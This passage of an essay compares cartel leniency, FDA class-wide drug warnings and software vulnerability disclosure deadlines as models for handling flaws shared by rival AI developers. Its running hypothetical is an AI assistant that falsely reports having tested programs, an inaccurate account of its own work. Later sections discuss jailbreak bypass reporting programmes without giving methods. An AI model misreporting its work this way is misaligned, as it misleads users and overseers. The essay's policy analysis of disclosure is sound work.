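Authorities can count only the cartels they discover, so a large number of confessions could mean either that leniency is working or that there are many cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modeled how discoveries should change after an authority introduces leniency, if leniency works. They should rise at first, as existing cartels confess, and later fall below their old level because fewer companies form new ones. In 20 years of US cartel cases, discoveries rose after the 1993 leniency reform and then fell, consistent with leniency both exposing cartels and deterring them.

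The fall is ambiguous evidence, because cartels might instead have become better at hiding. Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the EU's leniency programme was effective, while Peter Ormosi's estimates suggest at least a small improvement in detection. Leniency can backfire if it brings in so many easy cases that an authority has less time to pursue cartels that nobody reports.

Companies may also confess only when they expect to be caught anyway. Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated that 80% to 90% of leniency applications to the US Justice Department came after it had already opened an investigation. Those confessions may have helped prove the cases, but they did not uncover the cartels. Even Mercedes-Benz may have confessed to a cartel that was already over. The CMA says the advertising agreement ended in September 2017 and the agreement on scrapped cars in May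 2018, about four years before it opened its investigation.

Some companies seem to be good at using leniency programmes. Marvão (2014), in *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism*, found that the EU gave larger fine reductions to companies that had been in more than one cartel, and to their partners. She suggests that these companies may learn how to cheat or how to report. Mercedes-Benz hosted the meeting that produced the Charta and circulated later versions of it, but paid no fine. That seems unfair, but denying immunity to organisers would exclude some of the companies with the best evidence.

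Immunity from fines doesn't protect a company from lawsuits by its victims. In the US, a cartel's customers can sue for three times their losses. A 2004 law known as ACPERA reduces what a company with leniency has to pay if it helps the victims sue, but critics doubt that this is enough. One of them is John Taladay, who wrote "Why ACPERA isn't Working and How to Fix it" for Competition Policy International's essay collection *25 Years of Leniency* (2019).

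For AI developers this problem would be worse, because confessing to a pact would also expose the flaw. Suppose each company loses another 15 in lawsuits and departing customers once the flaw is public, no matter which one confesses. Silence is now worth 4.5 to each company instead of 6, and confessing alone costs 15 instead of nothing. Alder should then confess only if it thinks Birch is more than 49% likely to do so, up from 23%. Immunity from antitrust fines would do much less to break a pact about a dangerous flaw than one about prices, unless the fines were very large.

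### Would antitrust law reach a pact between AI developers?

The recycling decision suggests that European and British law could apply to a pact to hide a safety flaw. The CMA treated the carmakers' understanding as illegal "by object", meaning harmful to competition by its nature, so it did not have to prove that any buyer had chosen a different car because of it. The understanding was illegal even though the Charta was not binding and some employees thought they were preventing misleading claims. Companies that went to the meetings without publicly distancing themselves from the agreement were also liable. By that standard, one AI developer's remark at a conference and another's reassuring answer could be enough to form an illegal agreement.

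The CMA accepted that recyclability may not have mattered much to many buyers. It was enough that some might have cared and that the carmakers thought they could compete over it. Both points should be easier to show for the safety of AI models, which developers already advertise. If Alder and Birch agreed not to publish how often their assistants falsely report having tested a program, customers could not compare the assistants on this, and neither company would gain much by doing better. EUbusiness' *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel* quotes the Commission's vice-president, Teresa Ribera, saying the Commission would not tolerate cartels that "suppress customer awareness" of greener products. An authority could make the same argument about safer products.

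The carmakers' agreement stopped them from boasting, which is an ordinary part of competition, whereas a pact about a flaw would stop developers from publicising their own faults. Companies rarely compete that way, and if two assistants had exactly the same flaw, publishing it would not help a customer choose between them. An authority could answer that without the pact, each developer would have tried to fix the flaw first and advertise the fix. The diesel decision supports this answer, because the Commission punished an agreement that held back a technical improvement.

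The developers might also say that they kept quiet to protect users from attackers. That would be a good defence of a short embargo while they repaired the flaw, but not of an agreement with no end date.

American law is less predictable. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against dentists who had jointly refused to send patients' X-rays to insurers that wanted to check whether treatments were worth paying for. That refusal resembles a pact to keep safety evidence from customers. But in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court held that a professional body's limits on dentists' advertising could need a fuller examination of their effects before a court condemned them. A pact to hide an AI flaw would probably lead to a long argument about whether it had harmed competition, not just users.

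Antitrust law also makes developers nervous about sharing safety information, even when they have good reasons to share it, and it can do nothing about parallel silence, where each developer stays quiet without an agreement. When Google said nothing for seven weeks about Gemini's break-ins, it had no pact to confess to, as far as anyone knows, so a promise of immunity could not have made it disclose them sooner. If Alder and Birch each benefit from silence separately, breaking up a pact between them before the flaw became public would not make either of them disclose it.

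## Drug side effects shared by a whole class of medicines

Drug regulation can reveal a shared danger even when each company has its own reason not to disclose it. In the United States, drug makers must report serious side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require the same warning on every medicine in the same class.

Drugs in the same class act on the body in the same way. Statins, for example, all lower cholesterol by blocking the same enzyme, and all can damage muscles. If a side effect comes from the way a class works, rival companies' drugs will probably share it, much as AI models can share a fault that comes from a common training method.

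A drug maker has good reason not to be the first to warn of a side effect that its competitors' drugs may share. A doctor who reads a new warning on one company's drug can switch patients to a competitor's. The first company loses sales, and the patients may be no safer, because the other drug may carry the same risk without a warning. But a company that warns early can cite the warning in its defence if patients sue.

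### How one report becomes a warning on every drug

A drug maker that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction has 15 days to report it to the FDA, according to *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* on eCFR, the government's online text of the rule. Serious reactions include death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's current label doesn't list it. Makers report other reactions every quarter for the first three years after approval and then every year.

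The maker must report a reaction even if it doubts that the drug was the cause, but it may deny that the report is an admission, which makes reporting less legally risky. The report must also give the date on which the maker received the information, which carmakers don't have to give their regulator. If a maker fails to report, the FDA can withdraw its approval of the drug. For reactions in follow-up studies, however, the 15-day deadline applies only if the maker concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the reaction.

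Doctors and patients can report to the FDA too, so a maker can't be sure that its silence will keep a side effect hidden from the regulator. The FDA pools all these reports and looks for a signal, meaning a pattern worth investigating. One common method compares proportions. If 5% of the reports about a drug mention liver failure, but only 1% of the reports about other drugs do, the ratio of five suggests a problem. If a whole class shares the side effect, however, comparing each drug only with its closest rivals would give a ratio of about one and show no signal.

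In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require a label change when the agency decides that a serious risk belongs on the label. The FDA's draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025) describes the process when several makers are involved. The agency sends them all letters on the same day, and each has 30 days to submit a new label or object. The discussion period, normally up to 30 days, ends on the same date for all of them. Within another 15 days, the FDA approves the new labels or orders any company that still disagrees to change its own, so one company's refusal does not delay the others' warnings.

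A company that receives an order has 15 days to comply, so the whole process takes about three months without extensions or appeals. Defying an order carries fines of up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding, which are small for a large drug maker. The company also cannot legally ship the drug to other states while it is in violation, which is a much bigger threat.

Under such a system, neither Alder nor Birch would have to warn customers alone. Suppose again that each would lose 100 if exposed, 30 if it disclosed alone and 15 if both disclosed. With a 20% chance of exposure, each loses 20 on average by staying silent. Alder would now gain by telling the regulator, because Birch would have to publish the same warning on the same day and Alder would lose only 15.

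With a 10% chance of exposure, silence carries an expected loss of only 10, so both companies would still prefer it. The regulator then needs a penalty for failing to report. If exposure would also reveal that Alder had broken the reporting rule, the penalty P must satisfy 0.1 × (100 + P) > 15, so P must be more than 50. Simultaneous warnings solve the coordination problem, but they can't make a company report a flaw it would rather hide even if its rival were willing to disclose.

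### Antidepressants and suicidal thoughts in young people

The antidepressant case shows how much depends on the regulator quickly extending its checks from one drug to the whole class. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FDA's Role in Protecting the Public Health* (2005), an FDA reviewer asked in 1996 whether Pfizer's Zoloft was making children in trials more suicidal. In 2003 GlaxoSmithKline gave regulators an analysis showing increased suicidal thinking and behaviour in its trials of Paxil in children. The FDA then asked another reviewer, Andrew Mosholder, to check the data on competing drugs.

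GlaxoSmithKline's report led to an investigation of its rivals, but the warnings came at different times. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills dates the FDA's warning about Paxil to 19 June 2003. In August, Wyeth added a warning to Effexor's label about hostility, suicidal thoughts and self-harm in children's trials. The FDA later asked Wyeth to replace it with a general caution that appeared on all major antidepressants, according to California Healthline's *Wall Street Journal Examines FDA Actions on Warnings*. Officials thought Wyeth's wording conflicted with the agency's view that nobody had confirmed a causal link. The change gave Wyeth the same warning as its rivals, but that warning was weaker than the one it replaced.

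Mosholder concluded in December 2003 that the drugs were associated with suicidal behaviour in children. That month British regulators advised against all but one of them, Prozac, for depressed patients under 18. FDA managers disagreed with Mosholder and did not let him present his analysis to the agency's outside advisers in February 2004. A second FDA analysis that August reached essentially the same conclusion.

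On 15 October 2004 the FDA told the makers of all antidepressants to add a boxed warning, its strongest kind. FDA's *Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications* describes the agency's combined analysis of 24 trials of nine drugs, with more than 4,400 patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo. None of the patients killed themselves.

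Single trials could easily have missed this difference. The average trial had about 180 patients. If half took the drug, one would expect about four cases in that half and two in the other, a gap that often arises by chance. With all the trials combined, the expected numbers are about 88 and 44, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. A company could therefore honestly believe that its own results were inconclusive, while the FDA could see the pattern because it had every company's data.

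The agency's list of affected products had 32 brand names, many for drugs that were not among the nine in the analysis. Psychiatric Times' *Reexamining the Link Between Antidepressants and Suicidality in Children and Adolescents* notes that the differences between individual drugs were not considered large enough to justify exemptions. The drawback of warning about a whole class is that if one drug is safer, its maker gets no credit for it and has less reason to develop another safer drug.

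Warnings can also frighten people away from treatment they need. Some researchers have argued that the 2004 warning reduced antidepressant use among young people and so led to more suicides. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) reviewed that research in *Duty to Warn* and concluded that the trial evidence justified the warning.

It is hard to tell what Wyeth lost by warning early, because the publicity affected its competitors too. Pink Sheet's *Effexor Will Rebound After “Cloud” Over Antidepressant Class Lifts, Wyeth Says* reports that Wyeth acknowledged that growth had stalled across antidepressants, but still expected Effexor's sales to exceed $3 billion that year.

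### Vioxx, Celebrex and Bextra

Painkillers such as ibuprofen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers, so companies developed drugs that mainly block COX-2. Merck sold Vioxx, and Pfizer sold Celebrex and Bextra. But COX-2 also helps the body make a substance that helps prevent blood clots, so all three drugs could plausibly cause heart attacks and strokes in the same way.

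In 2000 a Merck trial of about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in roughly 0.4% of those taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA could not yet order label changes, and the finding did not appear on Vioxx's label until April 2002, after long negotiations.

A later trial ruled out Merck's explanation by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 of 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 of 1,299 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. Its shares fell about 27% that day, whereas a carmaker's shares typically fall less than 1% around a recall. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits. Because it also gave up a product with annual sales of about $2.5 billion, it lost far more than a new warning would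 have cost.

On 17 December 2004, when Pfizer might have expected to pick up Merck's customers, the US National Cancer Institute stopped giving Pfizer's drug Celebrex to patients in one of the institute's trials. Serious heart problems or strokes had affected 1.0% of patients on a placebo, 2.3% on a lower dose of Celebrex and 3.4% on a higher dose. Early in 2005 Pfizer acknowledged that an unpublished 1999 trial in patients with Alzheimer's disease had also found more heart problems among those taking Celebrex.

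On 7 April 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, which could also cause severe skin reactions. The agency asked for boxed warnings on Celebrex and on related older prescription painkillers, including ibuprofen. Celebrex's sales fell from about $3.3 billion in 2004 to about $1.7 billion in 2005. R, the loss from staying silent when a rival discloses, was evidently high for Pfizer, because doctors and researchers knew its drugs worked the same way as Merck's.

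The three drugs may not have been equally dangerous. A trial of about 24,000 patients, published in 2016, found that moderate doses of Celebrex were no worse for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen.

### The trials that companies did not publish

Drug makers also kept quiet in parallel about how well antidepressants worked. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared trials published in medical journals with the FDA's files. A company seeking approval for a drug must tell the FDA about its trials in advance and later submit all the results, so the agency knows about the failed trials.

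A study of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants from seven companies found that the FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, journals never published 22, published 11 in a form that made them look positive, and published only three accurately. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. On average, the published results made the drugs look 32% more effective.

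For each of the 12 drugs, at least one trial was either unpublished or presented in a journal as a success against the FDA's judgement. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held results back or the journals had rejected them. Neither explanation requires an agreement between companies. If only one company had published its failures, its drug would have looked worse than rival drugs whose failures stayed hidden. Doctors could not treat silence as bad news, as unravelling requires, because they didn't know the trials existed.

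The FDA did know, but it was slow to tell anyone. At a hearing in September 2004, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Publication and Disclosure Issues in Antidepressant Pediatric Clinical Trials* (2004), the chairman said that 12 of 15 trials in depressed children had shown no benefit, and that only three of the 15 had been published as separate journal articles. He also said that the agency had several times refused to let companies add such failures to their labels. Janet Woodcock, an FDA official, replied that the evidence was still inconclusive, since drugs that work often fail in individual trials. That is true, but doctors could have taken it into account if they had seen the results. Companies' reports to a regulator inform the public only if the regulator publishes them.

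Public registration of trials was meant to solve this. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered before they began, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the trials without positive results, up from 11% for the older drugs, and had exaggerated the drugs' benefits half as much.

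The researchers' list of the newer trials suggests that registration helped. It gives a public registry number for 22 of the 30, and all 22 appeared in journals, although two appeared only in a combined article that made them look successful. None of the six unpublished trials had a number, but five of them tested vilazodone and may date from before registration was routine. Turner and colleagues add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting without any new rules. Enforcement has been weak, and more than $5 billion in potential fines for missing results has gone uncollected. The study measured reports of how well the drugs worked, so it doesn't show that companies became more open about side effects.

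### Weaknesses of the drug system

Most side effects are never reported to regulators. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that the typical study estimated that 94% of reactions went unreported. Doctors are especially unlikely to report a problem that is common anyway. When an elderly patient with arthritis has a heart attack, few doctors would think to blame a painkiller. Trials provided the decisive evidence against both Vioxx and the antidepressants.

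The reports also don't show how many people took each drug. Suppose one drug has 300 reports of a reaction and another has 100. If three million people took the first and 200,000 took the second, the second has five times as many reports per user. The FDA can estimate the number of users from prescription records, but publicity can distort the comparison by prompting doctors to report more cases.

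Warnings can take years. Eight years passed between the first FDA reviewer's question about Zoloft and the boxed warning on antidepressants. The 2007 law sped up only the last stage, because its deadlines start after the FDA has reached a decision. The agency can also extend the discussion when a change affects many products. Pink Sheet's *FDA Safety Labeling Change Guidance Seeks To Ease Class Confusion* calls label changes across large classes one of the agency's biggest problems.

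Makers of generic drugs, the cheaper copies that fill about nine in ten American prescriptions, must report serious reactions, but they can't add a warning on their own because their labels have to match the brand-name drug's. The FDA usually contacts them only after it has approved the brand's new label, and they then have 30 days to submit the change.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed patients to sue a brand-name maker for failing to warn them. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), it barred similar claims against generic makers because they could not have changed their labels. Generic makers, which sell most of the pills, therefore have little financial reason to look for new side effects. In 2013, the FDA proposed letting them update their own labels, but it dropped the plan in 2018.

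### What carries over to AI

AI models don't fall into classes as neatly as drugs do. Nobody can tell by looking at two chatbots that they work by the same mechanism, and developers keep many training details secret. A regulator could instead group models by their failures. If one developer reported a flaw, the regulator could run the same test on every competing model and require a warning for each one that failed. Unlike the antidepressant warning, this would spare a developer whose model was safer.

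A clinical trial takes months or years, but a tester with access to several AI models can often compare them within days. Developers can also count how often people use their models, so they could report failures per million conversations, while drug regulators have to estimate the equivalent rate for side effects. Developers who run a model on their own computers can fix it for all users at once, whereas a drug's label can only warn people about a danger that remains.

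No US regulator can require the same warning on every competing AI product, as the FDA can for a class of drugs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends a system for reporting harm from AI, and suggests that existing regulators could act on some of what it uncovers. AI also has no equivalent of doctors, who see many patients, can recognise an unusual illness and don't work for the drug's maker. If a developer's AI assistant falsely reports that it has tested a program, each customer sees at most its own case, and only the developer has records of them all.

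## Software vulnerabilities: secrecy with a deadline

Drug makers report side effects because a regulator requires it, but software companies face pressure mainly from the people who find their flaws. Under a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who discovers a security flaw, or vulnerability, usually tells the company privately, gives it a fixed number of weeks to repair the flaw, and then publishes the details. This lets companies, even rivals, keep a shared flaw secret, but only until the deadline.

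### How the clock works

The deadline is counted from the day the researcher sends the company a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The company confirms the problem, writes and tests a repair, called a patch, and releases it to customers, who still have to install it. When the deadline passes, the researcher publishes the details whether or not a patch exists.

A researcher who gets no answer from a company can ask a coordinator for help. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the center checks the report, decides whether to take the case and then contacts the company. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes the flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already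 using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. If the company disputes the finding, CERT/CC publishes the company's statement too.

Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, currently allows 90 days. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, this will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the limit is seven days. The team has granted exceptions five times in 12 years.

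Until November 2026, Project Zero waited up to 30 days after a patch came out before publishing the details of a flaw, so that customers could install the patch before attackers learned them. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team dropped this delay because attackers with AI can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team also stopped making publication depend on whether a company had fixed the flaw, which often took several rounds of messages to settle.

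### Why a deadline speeds up repairs

Suppose postponing the repair of a security flaw saves a software company $10,000 a week, because its engineers can work on new features instead. Attacks on the flaw cost $50,000 a week on average, but the company bears only $5,000 of that and its customers bear the rest. The company therefore postpones the repair, because it gains $5,000 a week by waiting.

Now suppose a researcher will publish the flaw in 90 days, and that publishing it unrepaired would cost the company $500,000 in lost business. The company would have to delay the repair another 100 weeks to recover that loss, so it does better to finish before the deadline. But a deadline can be too short. If the patch takes six weeks to write and test, publishing after two weeks exposes customers for a month and gains them nothing. *The Oracle's Gambit* credits the economist Ashish Arora and his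 colleagues with the standard model of this problem, in which the best deadline is long enough to allow a patch but short enough to make the company hurry.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested part of the argument using flaws from the early 2000s. They estimated that publishing a flaw made a company that had not yet patched it nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if a company had a 4% chance of releasing a patch each week, publication would raise the chance to about 10% and cut the average wait from 25 weeks to 10.

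That estimate concerns the effect of publication itself. The best evidence on the threat of publication comes from Project Zero (2019), a set of answers that the team last updated in July 2025. Its researchers had previously let companies choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came. With deadlines, companies repaired all but 95 of 2,131 flaws before the details came out. Software companies were probably getting faster at repairs anyway. Project Zero also acknowledges that some put its reports ahead of other people's, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying repairs to flaws without a deadline.

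For Alder and Birch, an outsider who set a deadline for disclosure could raise the chance of exposure from 10% to nearly 100%. The average loss from staying silent would then rise from 10 to about 100, while a developer that disclosed alone would still lose 30. Even if an early repair cut the loss from silence to 40, each developer would still do better by disclosing first.

### When several companies share the flaw

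A patch from one company can endanger another company's customers. *The Attack of the Clones* examined 80 vulnerabilities in code that two applications shared. The patches for the two applications typically came out 11 days apart, and in one case 118 days apart. During that gap, an attacker could study the patched application and attack the unpatched one.

Companies that have the same flaw may also work faster to fix it, since none wants to be the last with an unsafe product. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that affected different numbers of companies and found that how quickly a company released a patch depended both on direct rivals with the same flaw and on companies in other markets that had it. Even a patch from a company in another market can bring the flaw to attackers' attention.

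An embargo until a common date closes the gap between patches, but it requires waiting for the slowest company and trusting everyone involved. Suppose each organisation that knows of a flaw has a 2% chance of leaking it in any month. If three organisations keep the secret for three months, the chance of a leak is about 17%. If ten keep it for seven months, the chance is about 76%.

Coordinators disagree about how many people to tell about a flaw. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can help fix it, often including companies whose products turn out not to be affected. Project Zero normally tells only the company responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider embargoes lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

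### Spectre and Meltdown

The best-known embargo among rivals concerned flaws in processors, the chips that run a computer's programs. To save time, processors guess which instructions a program will need next and start on them early. In 2017 researchers found that this shortcut could let one program read another's secrets, such as passwords. They named two groups of these flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, while Meltdown mainly affected Intel's.

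Project Zero told the three chip companies about the flaws on 1 June 2017. Its usual deadline would have expired on 30 August, but the repairs required changes to operating systems and to software inside the chips, so the companies agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018. The chip companies told large partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Apple in advance. Many smaller cloud companies, which rented out computers with the same chips, learned of the flaws from the news, months after their largest competitors had started preparing.

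The US government was not told either. Intel later told Congress that it had not warned US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, because it had seen no sign of attackers using the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had meanwhile told some customers, including the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. CERT/CC, which also had no warning, first advised the public to replace the affected processor. Few people could do that, and CERT/CC soon changed its advice to installing updates.

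The secret came out a week early. The developers of Linux, an operating system, work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change that would slow computers. In late December an AMD engineer asked them to exempt AMD's chips, explaining publicly that they were not vulnerable to the kind of attack the change was meant to stop. The Register, a technology news site, reported the flaw on 2 January. Google and the other researchers published their findings the next day, 216 days after Project Zero's first report.

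AMD's chips were not vulnerable to Meltdown, so AMD had a commercial reason to distinguish them from Intel's. An embargo is hardest to keep when one member can gain by showing it doesn't share the flaw. Several research teams had found Meltdown independently within months of one another, which suggests the secret could not have lasted much longer anyway.

### The PHP leak

In October 2026, a leak forced website owners to act before they had a patch for PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that PHP's maintainers released patches for two critical flaws on 21 October. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models.

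News of the vulnerability had already spread. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes fears that attackers using AI would exploit it faster than it could be repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), attackers had broken into servers that a researcher had left vulnerable as decoys, but nobody had reported large-scale attacks.

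The leak was disruptive, but it also let careful organisations protect themselves. Project Zero tries to provide some of that benefit without publishing the details of a flaw. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. He called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". That claim was easier to defend in 2025, because an attacker who can cheaply set AI to search a program may now find it useful to know which program has a serious flaw, though they might well have searched it anyway.

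### Telling an embargo from concealment

Suppose Alder and Birch agree to keep a flaw in both their assistants secret from the public until 1 March. To judge whether this is an embargo or a pact of silence, an outsider would want to know whether the end date is fixed, whether anyone outside the two companies knows about the flaw, whether the companies have warned the people at risk, and whether they are working on a repair.

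A disclosure date may not hold if only the two companies control it. If the chance of exposure is 10%, both prefer silence to joint disclosure, so they would rather postpone when 1 March arrives. If the chance is 20%, both prefer joint disclosure and have reason to keep to the date, and the agreement solves their problem of who goes first. In either case, an outsider who will publish on 1 March regardless makes the date credible.

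A developer has a reason to keep a flaw secret while it works on a repair, but that reason ends once customers have the repair. In the meantime, it can warn customers without giving the technical details. Alder could tell customers to run their own tests on any program the assistant claims to have tested, without explaining what causes the false reports.

| | Fixed end date | Outsider with the information | Warning to those at risk | Repair under way |
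|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1972–74 | No | The researcher, whom the industry partly funded | None to workers | No |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017–18 | Yes, after an extension | Google's researchers and academics | Large companies only | Yes |
| Gemini's break-ins, 2026 | None known | Irregular, which did not name Google publicly | The three companies affected | Finished by early August |

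The processor embargo left most of the people at risk without warning for seven months. But the researchers always intended to publish, and the companies used the time to write patches. The chemical companies' secrecy agreement involved neither a plan to publish nor work on a fix.

### Whether publication helps attackers

The main argument for keeping flaws secret is that publishing them gives criminals instructions. Project Zero's traditional answer was that publishing a few unpatched flaws makes little difference. A typical report describes only one of the several flaws an attack needs, so using it takes much more work. Anyone able to do that work could usually find other flaws, and a patch tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

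AI has weakened this answer by making it easier to turn a report into a working attack. It has also weakened the case for secrecy by threatening the three conditions that secrecy depends on. According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, a period of secrecy protects users only if attackers don't already know of the flaw, the company can patch it before attackers find it, and users can install the patch before attackers work out the flaw from it.

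If attackers have a 1% chance of finding a given flaw each month, they have about a 3% chance of finding it within three months. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to about 49%, and a one-month deadline would reduce it to 20%. This is why deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company would cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws it finds in other organisations' software, and to 45 for the rest. It gave a rising rate of independent rediscovery as one reason.

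Software companies told Project Zero that a deadline they can't meet might make them stop trying, or push them to repair the reported flaws before more dangerous ones. Project Zero is reducing its deadline in steps partly because of these concerns. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed should not override a process that depends on people and trust.

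### AI flaws without a patch

The case for an embargo is strongest when attackers could use a flaw and the company can repair it. Many failures of AI models meet neither condition. If Alder's assistant falsely reports that it has tested programs, attackers gain little from knowing this, but customers who know can check their programs the same day. Alder might need months of retraining to make the fault rarer and might never remove it, so an embargo that lasted until the repair was complete might never end.

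The August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible flaw that malicious people could soon use to cause harm and that has a feasible technical fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about such a flaw first and the public within 60 days, unless Transluce and the developer agree to wait longer while the developer works on a repair. It may also warn other developers whose models could share the flaw.

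For behavioural flaws such as deception, manipulation and flattery, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether the developer could and would fix the flaw in time, and whether publicity would help customers choose safer products. The false test reports would probably count as a behavioural flaw, so Transluce could warn the public about both Alder and Birch at once.

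Bypasses of a model's safeguards, often called jailbreaks, are harder to classify. They can make a model help with something dangerous, such as a weapon or a cyber-attack. Someone who reads a full description may be able to use it immediately, so Project Zero's argument that attackers still have most of the work to do doesn't apply. Transluce counts the most severe and widely usable bypasses as security vulnerabilities. It also allows itself to withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially about models whose weights anyone can download. Developers can't recall downloaded copies, so publishing a bypass for them could do lasting harm.

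A tester can disclose that a bypass exists without revealing the method. They could publish which models it affects, how serious it is and how often it works, and give the method only to the developers and a government body. The organisers of the prompt-injection competition did something similar. If no patch is possible, the method may have to stay secret permanently, but it would still make sense to set a fixed date for revealing that the flaw exists.

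### Where to report an AI flaw

Before a disclosure deadline can start running, the finder needs somewhere to send a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that most leading developers exclude safeguard bypasses from their disclosure programmes. They name Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, whose programmes, where they exist, cover ordinary security problems such as stolen data. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a bypass that worked on a wide range of dangerous requests. He received only an automatic reply.

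Google has said such programmes are the wrong tool because these problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block some whole classes of bypass after seeing a few examples. Both do this kind of testing and would benefit from better channels, but anyone can check the programmes' terms.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of ways to bypass their safeguards on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but only from approved participants who sign a secrecy agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws it has already fixed, unless it consents to publication. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Such an agreement protects the public while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed. After the fix, it mainly protects the developer's reputation, and it resembles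 an indefinite secrecy pact between rivals, except that the developer makes it with whoever found the flaw.

Anthropic's newer programme for bypasses related to hacking is more open. Anyone can report a bypass without a secrecy agreement, publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set up the programme after a reported bypass led the US government to cut off access to the company's Fable 5 model.

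One proposal would have an independent clearinghouse grade each report, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let the finder publish after a limited embargo. This would help with shared failure modes because no developer would have to decide whether to tell its rivals. Developers can already exchange some findings through an industry body, but that doesn't inform the public.

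FLARE-AI, a common reporting system proposed by Longpre and others, would provide part of what is needed to disclose AI flaws by a deadline. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents. Only three accepted anonymous reports, eight coordinated with other organisations and nine allowed public disclosure. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, so someone reporting one flaw to several developers had to start again each time. With FLARE-AI, the finder answers a few questions about the type of flaw, fills in one form and chooses which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. FLARE-AI does not publish the reports, so the finder or a coordinator such as CERT/CC would have to set the deadline.

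### More reports than repairs

Better reporting can overwhelm the people who must fix the flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI models have found in other organisations' software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, since some reports were recent and a maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger.

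As a result, Anthropic missed its own 90-day deadline for publishing some serious flaws. It acknowledged this in November 2026 and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Companies learn to ignore deadlines that finders let pass, but publishing thousands of unrepaired flaws on schedule would be reckless. Project Zero could defend its deadlines because it had published only 95 unpatched flaws in about a decade.

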